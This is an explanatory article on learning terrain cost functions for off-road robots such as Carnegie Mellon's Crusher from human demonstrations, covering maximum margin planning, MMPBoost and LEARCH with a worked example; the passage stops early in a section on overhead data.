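# Learning terrain cost maps for off-road robots from human driving demonstrations

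## Why an off-road robot needs a terrain cost map

Off-road robots drive themselves over natural ground, such as forest, desert or scrub. The robot receives a destination and has to find its own way there without a road to follow. Most systems assign each patch of ground a number, called its cost, and search for the route with the lowest total. The rule that assigns the costs therefore determines much of how the robot behaves. Engineers have usually written this rule by hand. In 2006, a group at Carnegie Mellon University began field tests of a learned rule on Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle weighing about six tonnes. A computer had learned the rule from routes people drew on maps. The group later used routes people drove to learn a second rule.

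An off-road robot needs a numerical terrain cost to decide when a detour is worthwhile. For example, a robot may face a wide belt of bushes with its goal on the far side. It can drive through 40 metres of bushes or go around over 100 metres of grass (the distances are invented for illustration). Early outdoor systems classified ground as passable or impassable and looked for the shortest route over the passable part. If bushes count as passable, the robot drives through every bush on its line, even where a clear way around would add two metres. If they count as impassable, it drives around every bush, even where the detour adds a kilometre, and it finds no route at all when light brush closes the only gap. Neither label makes the robot act like a sensible driver, who would push through when the detour is long and go around when it is short.

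Numerical costs let the robot compare the two routes. If a metre of grass costs 1 and a metre of bushes costs *b*, the 100-metre detour over grass costs 100 and the 40-metre route through the bushes costs 40*b*. The route through the bushes therefore has the lower cost when *b* is below 2.5. When *b* is 4, the robot takes the detour, but it would go through the bushes if the detour were longer than 160 metres.

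How much the exact costs matter depends on the terrain. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) compare three scenes in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*. In the scene with only solid obstacles and open ground, a wide range of costs gives nearly the same route. In the scene that adds bushes, any of several routes can be the best one, depending on the cost of bushes relative to open ground. In the scene with both bushes and grass, there are even more possible best routes. Natural terrain mostly resembles the mixed scenes, because it has slopes, ditches, small objects that a vehicle can climb over, and vegetation of many heights and thicknesses.

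David Silver, the first of these authors, shares his name with a better-known researcher. The author is a roboticist who finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2010, later worked at Google and Waymo, and was director of robotics at the driving company Wayve in April 2026, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Fireside Chat with David Silver*. The other David Silver led the reinforcement learning team at DeepMind and now runs the start-up Ineffable Intelligence, according to Christ's College, Cambridge. Kahn (2026) reported the move in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*.

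### Features, cost functions, cost maps and planners

A robot's perception software divides the ground into a grid of cells and takes several measurements of each one. These measurements, or features, make up the cell's feature vector. On Crusher, they included the height of the tallest object in the cell and the density of material at the level of the wheels, at the level of the hull and above the vehicle. A cost function turns a feature vector into one positive number, where lower means preferred. Applying the function to every cell gives a cost map, and a program called a planner finds the path through the map with the lowest total cost.

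In symbols, if *F*ₓ is the feature vector of cell *x* and *C* is the cost function, a path *P* costs

*C*(*P*) = Σ *C*(*F*ₓ), summed over the cells *x* on the path.

The costs have to be positive because a planner could otherwise lower a path's total indefinitely by circling over a cell with negative cost. Only the ratios between costs affect the route. Doubling every cost doubles the total of every path, so the same path still has the lowest total.

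Cost therefore expresses a preference, usually a mixture of several, rather than a measurable physical quantity. An operator may want the vehicle to be safe, arrive soon, save energy and stay out of sight, and may accept a little danger for a much shorter trip. Silver and colleagues point out that the weighting among such aims is seldom written down, and that people who drive well off road are poor at putting their preferences into words. A cost function is also harder to engineer than a passable/impassable system, because it needs a sensible value for every combination of features the vehicle might meet, rather than only a boundary between two classes.

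### Crusher and its task

Crusher came out of UGCV PerceptOR Integrated (UPI), a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. UPI joined two earlier efforts. The Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle (UGCV) effort had produced Spinner, a large vehicle designed from scratch to drive with nobody inside. PerceptOR dealt with software, and *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments* (Kelly, Stentz and colleagues, 2006) describes three years of its work on planning, perception, localisation and control. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *UGCV PerceptOR Integrated* page, the merger aimed for more speed and autonomy in complex terrain, with vehicle, sensors and software designed to make up for one another's weaknesses. Courtney Howard, writing in *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, described the DARPA-led effort as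 a roughly $35 million programme.

*Crusher Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle*, a 2006 brochure from the National Robotics Engineering Center, the Carnegie Mellon unit that built the vehicle, lists a length of 5.1 metres, a top speed of 42 kilometres an hour, and a motor in each of the six wheels. Crusher could climb a step of more than 1.2 metres, cross a trench two metres wide, and take slopes of over 40 degrees where the ground gave enough grip. A steel plate under the hull absorbed blows from boulders and stumps. Because such a vehicle can usually get across, it is often more useful to ask how much wear, delay and risk a crossing is worth than whether it is possible.

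*Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes the programme's task as driving safely from one point to another in the least time, given a series of waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart. Bagnell later said that Crusher typically covered 0.5 to 10 kilometres between waypoints. The vehicle had to find its own way from each waypoint to the next. Its onboard sensors produced terrain costs out to only about 60 metres, so at the start of most legs it could observe only a small part of the ground it had to cross.

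Because of that limit, the system combined costs from two sources. Before a drive, software extracted features from satellite or aerial images and aerial laser scans of the whole test area, which could cover hundreds of square kilometres, and a cost function turned them into a prior map. During the drive, cameras and lidar (laser range-finding) on the vehicle continually supplied features of the nearby ground, and a second cost function turned those into local costs. The software continually fused both sets of costs into a single map. Fusing the costs let the planner find a complete path from the vehicle's current position to the goal, including over ground the vehicle's sensors had not covered.

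The two cost functions also had to agree. If the prior map assigned grass five times the cost that the onboard function did, the fused map would show a jump in cost at the edge of sensor range, and the planner would route around a difference that did not exist on the ground.

Two planners then used the map. The global planner was Field D*, which repairs its existing path when costs change instead of starting afresh, and interpolates between grid points so that the path can run at any angle. Field D* doesn't account for how a heavy vehicle moves, so a local planner, a variant of an older system called RANGER, generated short manoeuvres that Crusher could physically carry out. It used the Field D* result to estimate the remaining cost from the end of each manoeuvre to the goal. Crusher started on the best one, and then the calculation ran again with fresh sensor data. The National Robotics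 Engineering Center, which built Crusher, reports on its *Off-Road Autonomy* page that this happened several times a second and that the vehicle averaged 12 kilometres between requests for human help even in the most complex terrain.

### Tuning the costs by hand

The standard way to obtain a cost function is to write a formula with adjustable parameters, run the robot, and change the parameters until it takes better routes. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell call this "guess-and-check" in *Learning to Search*. Published papers on robot navigation tend to cover it in a single sentence, usually stating that the costs were tuned for good performance.

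Crusher's early cost functions for both data sources were made this way and caused a lot of frustration. Describing rough terrain often takes dozens of features per cell, few of which have an obvious relation to cost. The person tuning is in effect searching a space with dozens of dimensions by taking small steps from the last attempt. Thirty parameters with only three candidate values each give more than 200 trillion combinations. Checking a single combination takes a real or simulated drive, and choosing the next one sensibly requires a detailed understanding of both the perception system and the planner, which few people on a project have.

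Tuning also has no natural end, and in practice people stop when they run out of patience. No theory connects a given set of parameters with good behaviour in places the robot has not yet visited. Even when a cost function works well enough, the tuner cannot tell how close it is to the best possible one.

Even a cost function that works needs frequent revision, because perception software changes constantly while a vehicle is under development. Each time an engineer adds, removes or redefines a feature, the cost function has to change as well. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, adds that changes to the planner can require the same work. For example, if the planner starts to widen obstacles on the map to allow for the size of the vehicle, the old costs no longer produce the same behaviour. New terrain may also require another round of changes. Bagnell reports that the code for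 assigning costs took more changes and more engineering effort than any other single piece of the code, and the project's version-control logs record several hundred such changes.

It was also hard to tell which component had caused a failure. If the vehicle drove over a stump it should have avoided, the perception system might have missed the stump, the planner might have searched badly, or the cost of stumps might have been too low. Engineers who did not know the right cost could not rule out the third explanation, and might spend days on the wrong component.

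These complaints call for some caution because they come from people who went on to build the alternative, but the same people had spent years on the hand-tuned system and describe its final version as performing very well. Silver (2010), in *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*, makes the more limited claim that manual tuning is extremely slow and, outside the simplest settings, typically falls short of the best result. Crusher could drive on hand-tuned costs, but the critics objected to the effort of tuning them and to having no way of telling how much better it might have driven.

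### Terrain classes and simulated vehicles

Engineers can make terrain costs easier to set by having a program classify the terrain first. People find it hard to write a rule that recognises a bush from laser returns, but easy to point at a bush. A supervised classifier learns from such labelled examples to sort map cells into bush, grass, rock, tree or dirt. The engineer then has only a few costs to set, and choosing a cost for "rock" is much easier than deciding whether a strong blue tint makes ground more or less dangerous. The Carnegie Mellon group first used this approach with overhead data. In *Experimental Analysis of Overhead Data Processing To Support Long Range Navigation*, Silver, Sofman and colleagues (2006) combined terrain classes with predictions of how well the vehicle could move over the measured shape of the ground, and tested the system over more than 50 kilometres of autonomous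 driving.

Even a perfect classifier can only identify the belt as bushes, though, and someone still has to choose the cost *b*. The classes can also suit the purpose badly. Engineers may work hard to separate two kinds of shrub that make no difference to a six-tonne vehicle, while a rare confusion between tall grass and a rigid post causes a collision. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how the robot will drive. Compressing dozens of features into one label also discards information, such as how dense a particular bush is. Labelling data and tuning the classifier add new work, which partly cancels the saving.

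Some groups reduced the labelling work by recording where a person drove and treating the undriven ground nearby as impassable. Those labels contain many errors. If a driver crosses a meadow along one edge, most of the meadow is labelled impassable even though it is drivable.

Physical simulation uses the shape of a patch of ground to predict what would happen to the robot on it, such as how far it would tilt or what forces it would meet. An engineer must still assign costs to tilt and force, though this may be easier than assigning them to raw features. Using the predicted probability of failure as the cost removes the need for tuning, but Silver and colleagues object that such a robot can optimize only for safety. It can't accept a slight risk in return for a much shorter route. It would also have trouble telling flat ground from gently sloping ground, or low sparse vegetation from somewhat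 taller vegetation, because the chance of failure is close to zero in each case. Accurate simulation from noisy sensor data is also difficult.

The same problem arises when a robot learns from its own driving to predict roughness or wheel slip, because an accurate prediction of slip does not determine how far the robot should detour to avoid it.

### Copying actions or recovering costs

If people can drive well but struggle to explain how, a robot might learn directly from their driving. The oldest approach of this kind doesn't use costs. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained a neural network, ALVINN, to predict steering angles from camera images, using recordings of a person driving. In *Off road obstacle avoidance through end to end learning*, Yann LeCun and colleagues applied the idea to a robot that steered around obstacles in open country at two metres per second.

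Over long routes this method has two problems. One is that errors build up. Bagnell considers a learner that makes *T* decisions in a row and errs with probability *ε* on situations like those in its training data. If mistakes did not affect later decisions, it would make about *Tε* of them in total. But a mistake takes the vehicle somewhere the human never drove, where the camera image resembles nothing in the training data and further mistakes become more likely. The first error can happen at any of the *T* decisions and can lead to up to *T* more, so the bound on total mistakes grows to the order of *T*²*ε*. In a video driving game, a learner of this type left the track three or four times per lap however much training data it had.

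Bagnell's remedy is to let the learner drive while the teacher supplies the correct steering angle, then retrain it on all the data collected so far. This method, called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), reduced failures in the game almost to zero with the same number of examples.

The other problem, which DAgger does not solve, is that a policy that maps the current view to an action can account only for what is in view. Bagnell and colleagues used DAgger to train a small aircraft to fly between the trees of a forest, and it did so nearly as well as a human pilot. In its remaining crashes, it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then flew sideways into it while avoiding the next one. The problem is larger for a ground vehicle with a goal a kilometre away. Whether to turn left or right at a thicket may depend on a ravine 400 metres further on, and for a policy that only copies actions to choose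 correctly, an engineer would have to build the consequences of each turn into the features beforehand. Ratliff and colleagues note that even a classifier that agrees with the driver on nearly every decision is likely to produce a sequence of decisions that never reaches a distant goal.

A planner already looks ahead in this way, but it lacks the costs. Inverse optimal control, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, keeps the planner and learns only the cost function. It searches for a cost function under which the observed behaviour is the best, whereas ordinary optimal control starts from a known cost function and searches for the best behaviour. Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem in 1964 for simple linear control systems, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell extended it to the general models of states and actions that robot planners use.

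A vehicle like Crusher learns from demonstrations, which are paths between two points that a person drew on a map or drove by remote control. The person needs a sense of how the robot should drive but doesn't need to know its software. If the team has stored the raw sensor data, a computer can recompute the features and relearn the costs from the same demonstrations after a change to the perception system, so engineers don't have to repeat the tuning. They can also hold some demonstrations out of training for testing, which gives them a measure of quality that hand tuning lacked. Bagnell also argues that a cost function transfers to new places better than a table of actions does, because the cost of driving through bushes stays about the same when the goal moves.

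A demonstration puts limits on *b* without the driver having to estimate it. If a driver takes 100 metres of grass to avoid 40 metres of bushes, *b* must be more than 2.5. If the same driver elsewhere pushes through 40 metres of bushes to avoid 200 metres of grass, *b* must be less than 5. Every value in between reproduces both drives exactly, so a learning algorithm also needs a rule for choosing among them.

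## Learning a cost function from a demonstrated path

The two drives in the bushes example left a range of possible costs. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) gave a rule for picking one value from such a range and a way to find it that still works with dozens of features and large maps. Maximum margin planning (MMP) looks for a cost function that gives each demonstration a lower total cost than every other path, by a margin that grows with the difference between the paths. LEARCH ("learning to search"), a later version that the Carnegie Mellon group used on Crusher, can represent more complicated cost functions.

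### From a path to an objective

MMP in its original form uses a linear cost function, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If *w* is the list of weights, a cell with feature vector *F*ₓ costs *w*·*F*ₓ, and a path *P* costs

*C*(*P*) = Σ *w*·*F*ₓ = *w*·*f*(*P*),

where *f*(*P*) is the sum of the feature vectors along the path. If the only features are "grass" and "bush", each with the value 1 where that plant grows and 0 elsewhere, *f*(*P*) simply counts the grass cells and the bush cells on the path. Learning the cost function means finding *w*.

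Suppose a person has demonstrated a path *E* between two points. If *E* is the best path, no other path between the same points can cost less:

*w*·*f*(*P*) ≥ *w*·*f*(*E*) for every path *P*.

Setting every weight to zero satisfies all of these inequalities, but then every path, including *E*, has zero cost. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning had the same problem.

MMP removes this answer by requiring *E* to win by a margin. A path that hardly differs from *E* needs to cost only slightly more, while a path over quite different ground should cost much more. A loss function *L* measures the difference. The simplest one, which Ratliff and colleagues give in *Learning to Search*, is 0 for each cell on the demonstrated path and 1 for each cell off it, so *L*(*P*) is the number of cells on *P* that the demonstration did not cross. (Silver and colleagues print the two values the other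 way round. This must be a slip, because it would require the widest margins over the paths most like the demonstration.) The constraint becomes

*w*·*f*(*P*) − *L*(*P*) ≥ *w*·*f*(*E*) for every path *P*.

Zero weights now fail, since the left side would be negative for any path that leaves the demonstration. The margin alone isn't enough, though, because if *E* has even a slightly lower cost than every other path, multiplying all the weights by a large number can make the gap arbitrarily wide without changing any route. MMP therefore takes the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints, as measured by ‖*w*‖², the sum of their squares.

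This determines the cost of the bushes for a given loss function. Suppose the loss is one unit for every metre off the demonstrated path. On the first drive the driver rejected 40 metres of bushes for 100 metres of grass, so the bushes must cost at least 40 more than the grass. On the second drive the driver rejected 200 metres of grass for 40 metres of bushes, so the grass must cost at least 200 more than the bushes. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are 2.4 per metre for grass and 7 per metre for bushes, a ratio of about 2.9. If every rejected path instead had to cost more than the demonstrated one by the same fixed amount, whatever its length, the ratio would be 3.75. The two drives are equally consistent with either ratio, so an engineer who chooses the loss function is still making a judgement about terrain, although a much smaller one than choosing the costs directly.

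The group usually replaced the 0-or-1 loss with one that rises gradually with distance from the demonstrated path. A route one cell to the side then counts as almost correct, which makes sense when the person who drew or drove the path was not accurate to the nearest cell. The gradual loss also worked somewhat better.

### Checking one path instead of billions

Each alternative path adds one constraint. Even a robot that can only step right or up has about 138 billion ways to reach a point 20 steps right and 20 steps up on a grid. But it is enough to check the path *Q* for which *w*·*f*(*P*) − *L*(*P*) is smallest, because if *Q* satisfies its constraint, every other path does too.

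Finding *Q* is an ordinary planning problem on an altered map. The program subtracts the loss from the cost of each cell and runs the usual planner. This step, called loss augmentation, artificially lowers the cost of ground away from the demonstration. If the demonstration still has the lowest cost on the altered map, then on the original map its cost is lower than that of every other path by the required margin. In their 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues found that paths planned on the altered maps were generally worse than those planned on the same maps without the subtraction, as they should be if loss augmentation is working.

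The planner can be any program that finds a lowest-cost path, such as the A* search algorithm, and this flexibility is a large practical advantage. The same learning problem can also be written as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that off-the-shelf software can solve, but it then needs a constraint for every possible move in every training map. Many path-planning problems are too big even to write down that way.

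Real demonstrations rarely satisfy the constraint exactly, so MMP allows a shortfall *s*, usually called slack, and penalises it. The task is then to minimise λ‖*w*‖² + *s*, subject to

*w*·*f*(*Q*) − *L*(*Q*) + *s* ≥ *w*·*f*(*E*),

where the number λ sets how much small weights matter relative to a small shortfall. Making *s* larger than necessary only adds to the penalty, so at the best solution *s* exactly equals the shortfall. Substituting that value removes the constraint and leaves a single quantity to minimise:

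*O*(*w*) = λ‖*w*‖² + *w*·*f*(*E*) − min over *P* of [*w*·*f*(*P*) − *L*(*P*)].

With several demonstrations, the program adds up their shortfalls. No shortfall can be negative, because *E* is one of the paths over which the minimum is taken, and its loss is zero.

A small shortfall also guarantees that the robot's planned path is close to the demonstration. Let *A* be the planned path, which is the lowest-cost path on the unaltered map, so *w*·*f*(*A*) is at most *w*·*f*(*E*). The minimum in the objective is at most *w*·*f*(*A*) − *L*(*A*), and therefore at most *w*·*f*(*E*) − *L*(*A*). The shortfall is *w*·*f*(*E*) minus this minimum, so it is at least *L*(*A*).

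### Correcting the weights

The objective is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl and has no false minimum in which a search could get stuck. But the bowl has creases, which occur at weights where the cheapest path switches from one route to another, and the slope is undefined there. MMP uses a subgradient, which at a crease is the slope of any one of the surfaces that meet. For a single demonstration it is

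*g* = 2λ*w* + *f*(*E*) − *f*(*Q*).

In each round, the program plans *Q*, computes *g*, and takes a small step in the direction opposite to *g*, replacing *w* with *w* − η*g*, where η is the step size.

Each step lowers the weight on features that the demonstration crosses more than the planned path does, and raises the weight on features that the planned path crosses more. The term 2λ*w* pulls all the weights gently towards zero. The loss affects the subgradient only through the choice of *Q*. A step can leave some cells with zero or negative cost, which planners such as A* cannot handle, so the program then moves the weights back to values that keep every cost positive.

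With a small constant step size, the weights quickly move close to the best solution and stay near it. If the steps instead shrink in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the round number, the weights converge to the best solution, but more slowly. Ratliff and colleagues also give a bound for a learner that receives demonstrations one at a time and must plan each route before seeing the demonstrated one. Over *n* demonstrations, its average loss is at most a constant times √((1 + ln *n*)/*n*). This bound doesn't depend on the size of the map, and it is about a seventh as large for 10,000 demonstrations as for 100. However, this version of the bound assumes that one fixed set of weights meets every margin, which is seldom true for human demonstrations.

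Engineers can build prior knowledge of the terrain into the learning problem. They can require one kind of ground to cost at least twice as much as another, or pull the weights towards a set of prior values instead of towards zero. They can also mark particular cells as bad choices in the loss function, which widens the margin by which the demonstrated path must cost less than any path through those cells.

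Before MMP, in 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng addressed the zero-cost problem by matching feature totals, so that the learner's routes cross as much of each feature on average as the expert's. With linear costs, the learner's routes then cost the same as the expert's whatever the true weights are. But very different routes can have the same totals, and the method returns a random mixture of several policies rather than a single policy. It also assumes that the expert is close to optimal in the robot's own model of the world. MMP instead returns a single cost function and judges it by whether the planner reproduces the path.

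### Following roads and hiding in trees

The first tests of MMP used overhead data. In one, Ratliff and colleagues sorted the pixels of a colour satellite image into five colour classes, then added blurred copies of the classes so that a cell's features also reflected what lay nearby. They trained one cost function on a single demonstrated path that followed a road, and another on a single path that kept to the trees. On a part of the image that neither path had covered, A* planned routes along roads with the first cost function and through the trees with the second, which Silver and Bagnell call "stealthy" behaviour in *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*.

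Both learners used the same features from the satellite image, but trees had a high cost in one map and a low cost in the other. A learned cost therefore reflects the demonstrator's preferences as much as the terrain. The only evidence here is pictures of a few planned routes, which show that the method can learn opposite preferences but not how reliably it does so.

The second test, which had numerical results, used features from a helicopter's laser scan of an area with buildings, grass and roads, including elevation, reflectivity, colour and local shape. On ground held out from training, the routes planned with the learned costs often matched the teacher's. When they differed, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

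The group compared MMP with two simpler methods on these data. One was a classifier that predicted the next cell from the features of the current position and the distance and direction to the goal. It typically chose the right cell 70% to 85% of the time, but the routes it produced were poor. Even at 85%, the chance of twenty correct steps in a row would be about 4% if errors were independent. The group had trouble finding good features for the classifier, so more work on it might have narrowed the gap with MMP.

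In the other, more informative comparison, a trainer marked regions of the map as low, medium or high cost and fitted a regression to those labels. The trainer understood the planner, could retrain after looking at the results, and had already seen the cost maps that MMP produced. The resulting map looked right, but the routes planned on it matched the held-out demonstrations much less well than MMP's did. Routes depend on the ratios between terrain costs, and a person can rank terrain sensibly by cost but still get those ratios wrong.

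### When weighted sums are not enough

A linear cost function adds a separate term for each feature, so it cannot represent interactions between features. For example, tall vegetation is harmless when sparse, and dense material is harmless when it lies flat, but something both tall and dense is probably a tree trunk. An engineer can add a "tall and dense" feature by hand, but finding enough such features requires much of the work that learning was meant to remove.

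*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* gives an example of a linear cost function failing badly. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues gave maximum margin planning (MMP) a greyscale overhead image, five blurred copies of it and a constant as features. The best linear combination MMP could find assigned a nearly uniform high cost to the whole map, so the planner drove in a straight line to the goal.

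Their remedy, MMPBoost, learned new features from the planner's mistakes. Whenever the planned path differed from the demonstration, the program collected cells on the planned path as examples of ground that should cost more, and cells on the demonstrated path as examples that should cost less. It trained a simple classifier or regression on the two groups, applied it to every cell of every map, and added the output as a new feature. The University of Washington lecture slides *Inverse Optimal Control* (2016) show this as a list of features that starts empty and gains one entry at a time, each learned from patches marked "high cost" and "low cost". On the greyscale image, the first learned feature was largely a road detector, although nobody had programmed it to recognize roads. MMPBoost also beat linear MMP with extra features hand-designed for the image.

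A further test used sensor data from several kilometres of remote-controlled driving, cut into 301 short examples. MMPBoost started from the features of the robot's hand-engineered cost system, which had taken weeks of field testing to tune, and within a few rounds achieved a lower average loss than that system. In one scene the engineered costs led the planner off a narrow track into dense woods, while the learned costs kept it on the track, as the driver had. The published loss covers only these 301 examples, with no separate test set, so it shows that the learned features could express the driver's choices better than the engineered costs did, but not that they would do so on new ground.

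### How LEARCH works

LEARCH keeps the idea of learning from the planner's mistakes and simplifies the rest. It starts from the same objective but allows any cost function *C* in place of the weighted sum. Consider a small increase in the cost of one particular feature vector *F*. The demonstrated path becomes more expensive in proportion to the number of times it visits cells with that feature vector, and the planned path *Q* does too. The shortfall is the difference between them, so the most useful change at *F* is proportional to

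*U*(*F*) = (visits by the planned path) − (visits by the demonstration).

These numbers are visitation counts. The cost should increase where *U* is positive, decrease where *U* is negative, and stay the same where the two paths visit equally often.

Applying these changes literally would achieve almost nothing. With dozens of measurements per cell, hardly any two cells have exactly the same feature vector, so the new costs would apply to the cells on the two paths and nowhere else. LEARCH therefore fits a regressor, a simple learned function that extends the changes to similar ground. Starting from a cost of 1 everywhere, it repeats five steps:

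1. Compute a cost map from the current cost function, subtract the loss, and plan a path for each demonstration.
2. Count how often the planned paths and the demonstrations visit each feature vector, and take the difference *U*(*F*).
3. Label each feature vector "raise" (+1) if *U*(*F*) is positive and "lower" (−1) if it is negative, with a weight equal to the size of *U*(*F*).
4. Fit a regressor *R* to these weighted labels.
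5. Multiply the cost function by the exponential of the regressor's output: *C*(*F*) becomes *C*(*F*) × exp(η*R*(*F*)).

On Crusher, the group kept the same loop but adjusted the counts to suit its planner and adjusted the weights and demonstrations to allow for imperfect drivers. The version of Ratliff and colleagues has no separate complexity penalty like λ‖*w*‖². It restricts complexity by using simple regressors and a limited number of rounds.

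After *K* rounds the cost function is

*C*(*F*) = exp(η₁*R*₁(*F*) + … + η*ₖRₖ*(*F*)), with *k* running up to *K*.

The exponential of any number is positive, so no step can produce a zero or negative cost. If the regressor keeps lowering the cost of some kind of ground, that cost approaches zero but never reaches it. MMPBoost had to run linear MMP inside each round to keep costs positive, which made it harder to program and slower to converge.

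The cost function is also non-linear, whatever the regressor. If the regressors are small decision trees, a single tree can pick out the cells that are both tall and dense. Even if every regressor is linear, the cost is the exponential of their sum, so each unit increase in a feature multiplies the cost by a fixed factor. If a feature has a total weight of 0.5, raising it from 0 to 10 multiplies the cost by 148. Cost functions of this form tend to have many small values and a few very large ones. Ratliff and colleagues argue that this suits robot planning, where sensible costs can differ enormously between patches of ground.

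Their experiments support the argument. One used a greyscale overhead image and blurred copies of it, much like the data on which linear MMP had already failed. Linear MMP again produced almost uniform costs and straight routes. Within six rounds, LEARCH with only linear regressors found a cost function that reproduced the expert's behaviour on a held-out region. Within 20 rounds, it reached a much better objective value than linear MMP reached in about 300. LEARCH also had a lower validation loss (the average loss on demonstrations kept out of training) in a more realistic problem with colour classes, texture and several spectral bands. Neither comparison added new features, so part of linear MMP's weakness came from the narrow range of its costs rather than from poor features.

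Ratliff and colleagues also prove that if a regressor could match the ideal change exactly, a small enough step would always improve the objective. In practice, LEARCH uses a simple regressor that only approximates that change, so the proof doesn't apply, and the evidence for the method is mainly its performance.

### A worked example

Suppose an expert can drive through either 8 cells of grass or 4 cells of bushes, and chooses the grass. Every cell starts with a cost of 1, the step size is 0.2, and the regressor outputs +1 for cells whose cost should rise and −1 for cells whose cost should fall.

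Initially, the detour costs 8 and the path through the bushes costs 4, so the planner goes through the bushes. The planned path visits only bushes, four times, and the demonstration visits only grass, eight times, so *U* is +4 for bushes and −8 for grass. The regressor outputs +1 for bushes and −1 for grass, and the program multiplies the cost of a bush cell by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, and the cost of a grass cell by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. The detour now costs 6.55 and the path through the bushes 4.89. After a second update, the detour costs less than the path through the bushes, at 5.36 against 5.97.

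| Updates | Cost of a grass cell | Cost of a bush cell | Detour (8 grass cells) | Direct route (4 bush cells) | Direct route less loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 6.55 | 4.89 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 5.36 | 5.97 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 4.39 | 7.29 | 5.29 |

Without a margin, learning would stop after the second update. To add a margin, we subtract a loss of 0.5 from the cost of each cell off the demonstrated path. A loss of 1 would reduce the bushes' initial cost to zero. The four bush cells carry a total loss of 2, so after two updates the direct route costs only 3.97 and the planner still chooses it. After a third update, the detour costs 4.39 and the direct route costs 5.29 with the loss subtracted. The planned path now matches the demonstration, so the visitation counts cancel and the costs stop changing.

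The extra update affects routes that nobody demonstrated. A bush cell costs 2.23 times as much as a grass cell after two updates, and 3.32 times as much after three. If the robot meets four cells of bushes with a 10-cell detour around them, it drives through the bushes after two updates but takes the detour after three. The expert's choice of an 8-cell detour required only a ratio above 2, so it doesn't show which behaviour is right.

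The weights of 4 and 8 made no difference here because the regressor could separate grass from bushes perfectly. They matter when two terrains have similar features, as tall grass and light brush might. A simple regressor then has to give both similar outputs, and the terrain with more visits has more influence on the result.

### Choosing the regressor

A complicated regressor can fit more intricate preferences, but it is also more likely to overfit the training paths. Engineers can choose a regressor by trying several and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss, which takes very little human time.

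A cost function that LEARCH builds from decision trees also becomes slower to evaluate with each round, because each round adds a tree. After 200 rounds, the robot would have to evaluate 200 trees for every cell. This matters little for a satellite map, where the computer calculates each cell's cost only once, but it matters more for onboard data, which the vehicle has to turn into costs while it drives. Stopping after fewer rounds saves time but reduces accuracy, because the last rounds make the fine adjustments.

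Linear regressors avoid the problem because a sum of linear functions is itself linear. However many rounds the training takes, the result is a single weighted sum followed by one exponential. Fitting the regressors by least squares also adjusts for differences in scale between features, which linear MMP is sensitive to. A feature whose values span a range ten times wider needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so linear MMP's penalty on large weights favours it merely because of its scale.

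A linear regressor, however, can't pick out the "tall and dense" cells. As a compromise, the group took linear steps as long as the objective kept falling. When it stopped falling, the program fitted one simple non-linear regressor, usually a small regression tree (a short series of yes-or-no tests on the features that ends in a number). The tree's output became a new feature instead of being added directly to the cost function, so later linear steps could raise, lower or cancel its weight. The final cost function then needs only a few trees, regardless of the number of rounds.

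Ratliff and colleagues compared four options on overhead data: linear regressors, neural networks, regression trees, and linear regressors with occasional tree features. The last worked best overall. The fully non-linear options often did better on the training paths but worse on the validation paths, the usual sign of overfitting. They note that the best option resembles the formulas engineers had often written by hand, which were mostly linear with a few special cases.

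On data from Crusher's onboard sensors, Silver and colleagues measured the validation loss with up to nine tree features. The first few reduced the loss, but adding more raised it again. The loss stayed between roughly 0.57 and 0.61, so the trees helped only modestly. Linear regressors and the exponential could already capture most of what the method could learn from those sensors.

### Ground the driver turned down

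Unlike the earlier systems that labelled all the undriven ground near a recorded drive as bad, LEARCH raises the cost of a cell only if the planner's current path runs through it. If that path has a lower total cost than the one the driver took, the cost of something along it must be too low. A bush beside the track that offers no shortcut therefore doesn't affect the update. If a driver crosses a meadow along one edge and LEARCH's planner crosses the middle on a path of the same length, both paths visit the same kind of grass equally often, so the counts cancel and the cost of grass doesn't change.

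LEARCH lowers costs along the demonstrated path only until that path has the lowest total cost, so it does not assume that all the driven ground is good. A demonstration may cross a bad ditch because every way around it is worse, and the ditch can keep a high cost as long as the alternatives cost more. Silver and colleagues credit this for the method's ability to generalise. They trained a cost function on a single path across a satellite image about 300 metres wide, and it produced similar behaviour between three new pairs of points on terrain not used in training.

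LEARCH still draws its labels only from the demonstrated path and the current best path. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a rival way of learning features, points out that MMPBoost's classifiers have the same limitation, whereas the rival method uses every state on the map and so can account for a new feature's wider effects. Replanning in every round partly makes up for this, because if a change sets the cost of other ground too low, the next planned path will tend to cross it, and LEARCH can then raise its cost. But LEARCH can correct such a mistake only where that ground offers a lower-cost route between the endpoints of some demonstration.

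## Learning costs from satellite and aerial data

The Carnegie Mellon group first used LEARCH on Crusher to make prior maps, which are cost maps of a whole test area made before the vehicle drives there. Overhead data is easier to learn from than onboard data because the features of every cell are available before training starts and don't change. In each round, the planner can therefore compute a complete route from start to goal, and LEARCH can compare it with the complete route a person chose.

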